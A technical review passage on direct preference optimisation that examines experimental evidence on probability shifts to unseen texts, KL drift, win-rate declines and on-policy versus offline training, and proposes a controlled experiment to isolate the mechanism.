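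The results should then give expected true reward next to the total probability on unseen responses, for the starting policy, the trained policy and the optimal policy. A shift raises expected reward whenever the responses that gain probability are better, on average, than those that lose it, even if they are worse than the winner. In the linear example, the move from the uniform policy to (0.09, 0.24, 0.67) takes most of its probability from y_1, so it raises expected reward if the reward of y_3 is above 2.2, even though the winner's reward is 5.5.

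Both baselines are necessary because a shift can improve on the starting policy and still fall well short of the optimal one. If the reward of y_3 is 3, that first move raises the expected reward from 3.17 to 3.43. Continued training on the same pair lowers it to 3.03, while the optimal policy's expected reward is 5.27. An experimenter who stopped early and compared the result only with the starting policy would report that favouring the unseen response had helped.

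## Testing whether language models behave like the small examples

In a three-response bandit, the compared responses usually hold most of the probability, so if both lose a lot of it, the unseen response must gain a lot. In a language model, the compared texts hold too little probability for this to happen. For example, a 100-token text whose tokens have an average log-probability of −1 has a probability of e^(−100), or about 4 × 10^(−44). Even if DPO reduced the probability of both texts in a pair to zero, the amount freed would be negligible. Unseen texts hold almost all the probability both before and after training, but training can change how it is distributed among them.

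Nearly every text a language model samples is absent from the preference data, so producing such text isn't enough to confirm the small examples. A softmax also can't produce the exact zero probability in the counterexample by Xu and colleagues. Language model training usually makes one pass over the data, whereas the bandit runs take hundreds or thousands of steps on the same comparison. The shared-parameter examples, including the one in which DPO correctly extrapolates to the best response, are closer to practice than the tabular ones, because pretraining has already determined which texts share weights.

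### Falling probabilities and output quality

Testing whether a shift is harmful requires sampling text from the trained model and scoring it. Rafailov and colleagues did this in 2024 for models that summarise Reddit posts. They measured how far the probabilities of preferred summaries in a held-out set had fallen below their reference values, and compared this drop with the win rate, the share of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. The win rate rose at first as the preferred summaries became less probable, and declined only after a larger drop. They conclude that some drop in probability may be necessary for improvement.

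Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar pattern in chat models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Neither a higher likelihood for the preferred texts nor a wider likelihood gap between preferred and rejected texts reliably meant better output. A curve that rises and then falls fitted the relation between likelihood and quality with about 25% less error than a straight line. Models that gave the preferred texts a higher likelihood tended to recall facts better, while those that gave them a slightly lower likelihood tended to produce more varied output.

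*Rethinking DPO* directly tests the prediction about lost probability by tracking the total probability of both responses in a pair. The experiment used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, trained on 1% of UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored responses from several language models. The total fell steadily under DPO but stayed high under BDPO, the paper's own method.

Two other methods in the same experiment help to distinguish the winners' loss of probability from drift away from the reference model. Adding a supervised loss on the winners pushed their probability towards 1, but the KL divergence from the reference also became large, so keeping the winners likely is not enough to prevent drift. DPO-Positive penalises the model when a winner falls below its reference probability. Like BDPO, it raised the winners' probability and stayed close to the reference.

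The paper infers from DPO's falling total that irrelevant or inconsistent text became more likely, but the texts that gained probability could equally have been good ones. The run also lasted 100 epochs, which the experimenters chose to make the dynamics visible, so it is weak evidence of the effect's size after one epoch.

If training uses a single pair and the loss never rises, BDPO guarantees that the winner keeps at least a fraction 1 − λ of its reference probability, where λ is the trained policy's weight in BDPO's mixture. At the recommended λ = 0.5, the winner's probability can fall by at most half. For the 100-token text above, that is a fall in log-probability from −100 to −100.7. The guarantee is a tight limit on the winner's fall but doesn't limit the probability of other texts, so BDPO can improve the text people see only through the shared weights.

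Separate runs give some evidence that BDPO helps. On IFEval, a test of whether models follow explicit instructions, the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 23.0 after supervised training, 25.3 after DPO and 27.2 after BDPO. At 7 billion parameters, DPO scored 72.7 and BDPO 74.3. The differences between DPO and BDPO could be chance, because each score comes from one training run and IFEval has 541 prompts, which gives the accuracy per prompt a sampling error of nearly two points. DPO also improved on supervised training here, so a loss function that permits bad solutions evidently does not always lead to them.

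### Drift and win rate in the 2024 experiments

The small examples also suggest that a policy can drift far from the reference without the change showing up in the DPO loss, and that the quality of its responses may suffer. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and SLiC, each at seven values of β. The win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence from the reference increased. Runs with a low β, which permit the most drift, often did best after only 25% of an epoch and then got worse as the divergence grew. The smallest model drifted furthest and deteriorated almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

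The timing rules out repeated passes over the data as the cause of these early declines. It doesn't rule out a poor choice of β or learning rate. Nor is the hump specific to DPO, since earlier work on the reward-model pipeline had found one too. Rafailov and colleagues fitted their results with the formula from that work,

R(d) = d·(a − b·log d), where d = √KL(π‖π_ref),

which peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). It halved the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself, but a quadratic in d did about as well, so the fit is no evidence for a particular mechanism.

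Length is another possible explanation for the hump. People and judge models often prefer longer answers, and DPO can exaggerate this preference. Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty in experiments at 2.8 billion parameters, which changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence but didn't remove the hump. They also found that length predicted the implicit reward much better in weaker models and under tighter KL budgets.

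In the bag-of-words example, training favoured texts that repeat the word distinguishing the winner from the loser. If winners tend to be longer than losers, the same process will favour texts longer than any winner. An experiment that removes the effect of length may therefore remove one instance of the mechanism it is meant to test.

Song and colleagues come closest to intervening on the mechanism itself. They compared DPO with HyPO, their version with a KL penalty on sampled text, on summarisation after one epoch, with three seeds each:

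| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

A divergence of 69 is very large for summaries of at most 53 tokens. The larger DPO model is about 10^30 times as likely as the reference to produce one of its own typical summaries. For HyPO, the factor is still about 10^21. When Song and colleagues trained both methods for five epochs, HyPO again stayed closer to the reference than DPO did.

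The result fits the prediction that penalising drift on sampled text improves quality. But given the hump, a DPO run with a larger β or an earlier stop might also have improved by drifting less. Ruling this out would require comparing the methods at equal KL divergence, with β tuned separately for each. Song and colleagues also note that HyPO's win rate remains below published results for PPO, so the missing penalty may explain only part of the gap between DPO and PPO.

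One chat experiment trained only the last four layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. DPO raised the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares answers, from 26.0% to 28.4%, but lowered its MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75. HyPO scored 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 8.09 on MT-Bench.

### Mismatched data in the 2024 experiments

Xu and colleagues tested whether DPO performs worse when the preference data differ from what the model would write. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, and then applied DPO with SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels answers for both helpfulness and safety. The table gives the share of safe answers and a helpfulness score relative to an existing model.

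| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on Alpaca | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after extra supervised training on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| DPO on newly generated answers, first round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
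| DPO on newly generated answers, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO, starting from the Alpaca model | 99.5% | 1.69 |

Xu and colleagues credit the rise from 55.4% to 71.8% to a smaller mismatch between the reference model and the preference data. But the extra supervised training used safe answers, so it could have made the model safer without changing how DPO behaves. It would be fairer to compare this result with DPO applied to an Alpaca model that had first been trained on equally safe answers from a different source.

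The two filtering steps change what the model learns from the labels. In a pair of unsafe answers, the winner is also unsafe, so removing such pairs should improve safety even if unseen responses have no effect. Removing pairs of safe answers leaves only comparisons that favour safety, and helpfulness fell accordingly. The newly generated answers reduced the mismatch, but a learned reward model labelled them, so both the answers and the labels changed. PPO performed well despite the original mismatch, which supports the case for sampling during training, though it also relied on a separate reward model.

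The most severe failure was in competitive programming. On CodeContests, Code Llama with 34 billion parameters solved 15.2% of the test problems after supervised training, 22.4% after PPO and none after DPO. The experimenters did examine sampled output in this case. The DPO model wrote many meaningless fragments of code, and its output was plainly worse than that of the model they started from.

But PPO received its reward from running each program on test cases, so it could not exploit errors in a fitted reward model, and the comparison wasn't between DPO and the reward-model pipeline. DPO learned from stored correct and incorrect programs. When Xu and colleagues used test cases to label fresh programs for an iterative version of DPO, it solved 3.2%, still far below the starting model.

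Differences in tuning could plausibly explain the programming results instead. With a batch size of 64, a basic version of PPO cut the success rate on the introductory problems of APPS, another programming benchmark, from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference model towards the trained one raised it to 44.4%. Testing only the basic version would have made PPO look like a failure. A comparable search for good DPO settings might have prevented some of the collapse. Because the reference model moved, the success of the best PPO runs also can't be attributed to a penalty tied to the original model.

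### Controlled evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments rule out some of these alternatives. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trained Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters on summaries labelled by a "gold" reward model. The same reward model then judged the output, so errors by human labellers cannot explain a decline. At β = 0.01, most methods, including DPO and a version of DPO with a length penalty, reached their best win rate after 30–40% of the data and then deteriorated as the KL divergence rose. The declines were a problem mainly at low β, so weak regularisation remains part of the explanation.

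They connect the decline to the way in which DPO resists drift. Let ρ be the amount by which the winner's log-ratio, log(π/π_ref), exceeds the loser's. Near the start of training, the loss for one pair is approximately

log 2 − βρ/2 + β²ρ²/8.

The middle term rewards a wider gap, and the squared term penalises it. If both texts were fresh samples from the model being trained, the average gradient of ρ²/2 would be twice the gradient of the KL divergence, so the squared term would act as a KL penalty. With stored texts, this holds only while the model is close to the one that generated them. As the model drifts, the squared term stops penalising drift on the texts the model now produces.

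Their remedy multiplies each pair's loss by the product of the two texts' probability ratios, π/π_ref, up to a maximum. (The printed formula takes the larger of the product and the limit, but capping the weight requires the smaller.) When both texts have become much less likely than under the reference model, the weight is close to zero and the pair hardly affects training. At β = 0.01, this kept the divergence much lower and avoided the decline. Nguyen and colleagues compare the effect to early stopping, and training on stored texts can't correct what happens to texts that the reference model almost never writes. The result is therefore consistent with DPO moving the model too far from the reference, but it doesn't identify unseen texts as the reason.

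Barla and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 34 billion on UltraFeedback for several epochs. They measured the win rate against the starting model on 805 AlpacaEval prompts. DPO's win rate rose during the first few epochs on every model and then dropped substantially. The win rate of PEPO, their pessimistic ensemble, rose and then levelled off when the ensemble had enough members. At each method's best epoch, PEPO's win rate was 76.1% on the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 87.2% on Mistral, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for χ²PO.

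The most obvious alternative explanation for DPO's drop is that it trained for too many epochs. PEPO's stability is also hard to interpret, because each ensemble member trains on only its own share of the data. With three members and the same batch size, each member takes a third as many steps per epoch as DPO, so PEPO's advantage late in training may come partly from less training. It would help to plot both methods against the number of updates and to test an ensemble that averages its members instead of taking the lowest value. All the language-model runs used β = 0.1, one learning rate and a single seed, and the reported errors reflect only variation in the choice of prompts.

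The acceptance rate of PEPO's exact sampling method is a more direct sign that the preference data do not fully determine the trained model. PEPO trains the members of an ensemble on different parts of one dataset, and the method accepts a proposed response more often when the members agree on it. Barla and colleagues found that acceptance fell towards zero with more epochs, which means the members were putting their probability on different texts. Long texts exaggerate such disagreement, though. Two models that agreed on 98% of the probability at every token might still overlap on only about 2% over 200 tokens.

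Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, ran the best controlled comparison of stored and fresh data. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote two summaries of each post, and a larger reward model labelled them. Offline DPO then trained on these pairs for five epochs. On-policy DPO generated new pairs with the current model and labelled them before each of its five rounds. Over five runs, offline DPO levelled off early and got worse after the first epoch, while on-policy DPO kept improving.

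Both versions use the same loss, labeller and starting model. The offline pairs came from the reference model, so an initial mismatch between the data and the model cannot explain the on-policy version's advantage. But the on-policy version was also trained on five times as many different pairs. Its advantage could come from the new pairs, from sampling the current model, or from both. A third version that draws new pairs from the original model in every round would separate these two effects.

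Kim and colleagues attribute the gain to coverage, because each update brings the model closer to the target and the next batch therefore contains more of the texts that matter. In a linear softmax model with Bradley-Terry labels, they prove that the error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds if each batch is large enough. Data from the starting policy alone can't match this rate in the worst case. The proof assumes that the policy class contains the optimal policy, which nobody can check for a language model.

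In contrast to the reports of decline, their larger experiment found that DPO improved the model. Three epochs of ordinary offline DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model raised its length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 32.0% to 41.3% and improved its scores on all six general benchmarks. On-policy DPO reached 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% in successive rounds, so the offline version did better than only the first on-policy round. The learning rate was 3 × 10^(−7), and longer or more aggressive training might have given a different result.

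Training on fresh samples does not guarantee stability either. REBEL, which regresses on reward differences and uses the latest policy as its reference, peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. The decline is small enough to be noise, but Kim and colleagues had predicted it. Moving the reference weakens the constraint that keeps the policy close to the original model, much as repeatedly resetting the reference did in the bandit with an exact KL solution.

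### What to measure

The DPO loss is a poor guide to the quality of generated text. Rafailov and colleagues found hardly any relation between win rate and either the loss or the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly. Barla and colleagues found that stopping at the lowest evaluation loss gave a worse model than stopping at the highest win rate. Their timings suggest that generation quality can be monitored during training, since an epoch on the 8-billion-parameter model took 3.6 hours, and generating and judging answers to all 805 prompts took about half an hour. They nevertheless reject early stopping because they consider such monitoring impossible.

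An experimenter should sample and score text at every checkpoint, on prompts that were not used to choose the settings. The judge should be different from the model that labelled the pairs, because otherwise a policy that exploits the labeller's errors will appear to improve. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points from the prompts alone, and variation between training runs adds to this.

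The same samples can be used to estimate the KL divergence from the reference model, but the stored pairs cannot. Plotting win rate against this divergence, as well as against training steps, shows whether one method is better at the same divergence or has just stayed closer to the reference model. The same plot should include average response length and a length-controlled win rate.

Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs that need no judge, both based on the ten most likely next tokens. The first is a rise and then a fall in the entropy among these tokens, which is high when the ten are about equally likely. When preferred texts begin to lose probability, the entropy usually rises because the alternatives become closer to them in probability. If it then falls, the alternatives may have become more likely than the preferred tokens. A single reading is ambiguous. With only two tokens,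 for example, the entropy is 0.72 bits when the preferred one has a probability of 0.8, 1 bit at 0.5 and 0.72 bits again at 0.2. The second sign is a fall in the combined probability of the top ten, which means that sampling will more often pick an unlikely token. This can lead to incoherent text or sudden switches of language.

These signs predicted worse output across several training settings, but they describe the shape of the distribution, not the quality of the responses that gained probability. They are best used to decide when to look at samples more closely.

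### An experiment that would isolate the mechanism

The existing experiments lack a category of unseen text chosen in advance. Summarisation would be a good setting for one. Suppose the reference model ends about 5% of its summaries with a question. The experimenter could remove all such summaries from the preference pairs, so the category would be unseen but still common enough to count in samples.

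As in the small examples, the experimenter then defines two gold rewards that differ only on the unseen category. One gives a bonus for ending with a question, and the other gives a penalty. Both produce the same labels, so the experimenter can train one model and score it under each reward.

Six versions of training would separate the main explanations:

- DPO on a fixed set of pairs.
- The same, with a KL penalty on text sampled from the current model.
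- A reward model fitted to the fixed pairs, followed by PPO with a KL penalty.
- DPO on new pairs from the reference model in each round, without summaries that end in a question.
- DPO on new pairs from the current model in each round, also without them.
- DPO on new pairs from the current model, with nothing removed.

Comparing training on fixed pairs with training on new pairs from the reference model measures how much reusing data hurts. Sampling the pairs from the current model instead, with the category still unlabelled, measures how much on-policy sampling helps. The final version adds labels for the category, like adding y_3 to the comparisons in the bandit. This version needs a separate run for each gold reward because the labels now differ between rewards.

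Every version should use the same number of pairs and updates, and the two texts in a pair should have similar lengths. If the labels are drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, the amount of label noise is known. Each method needs the same number of trials to tune β and the learning rate, then runs with at least five seeds at the chosen settings. With 2,000 sampled summaries per model, an increase from 5% to 7% would be 2.7 times its standard error.

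The experimenter should compare the methods at equal KL divergence, since any method that barely changes the model will leave the share of questions near 5%. If the share rises under plain DPO but not with the KL penalty, the missing penalty on sampled text is the likely cause. If it rises as much under PPO, the more likely cause is how both models extrapolate from the pairs. If the gold score falls while the share stays at 5%, questions did not cause the decline, and the experimenter should look at length, repeated data or other kinds of text.
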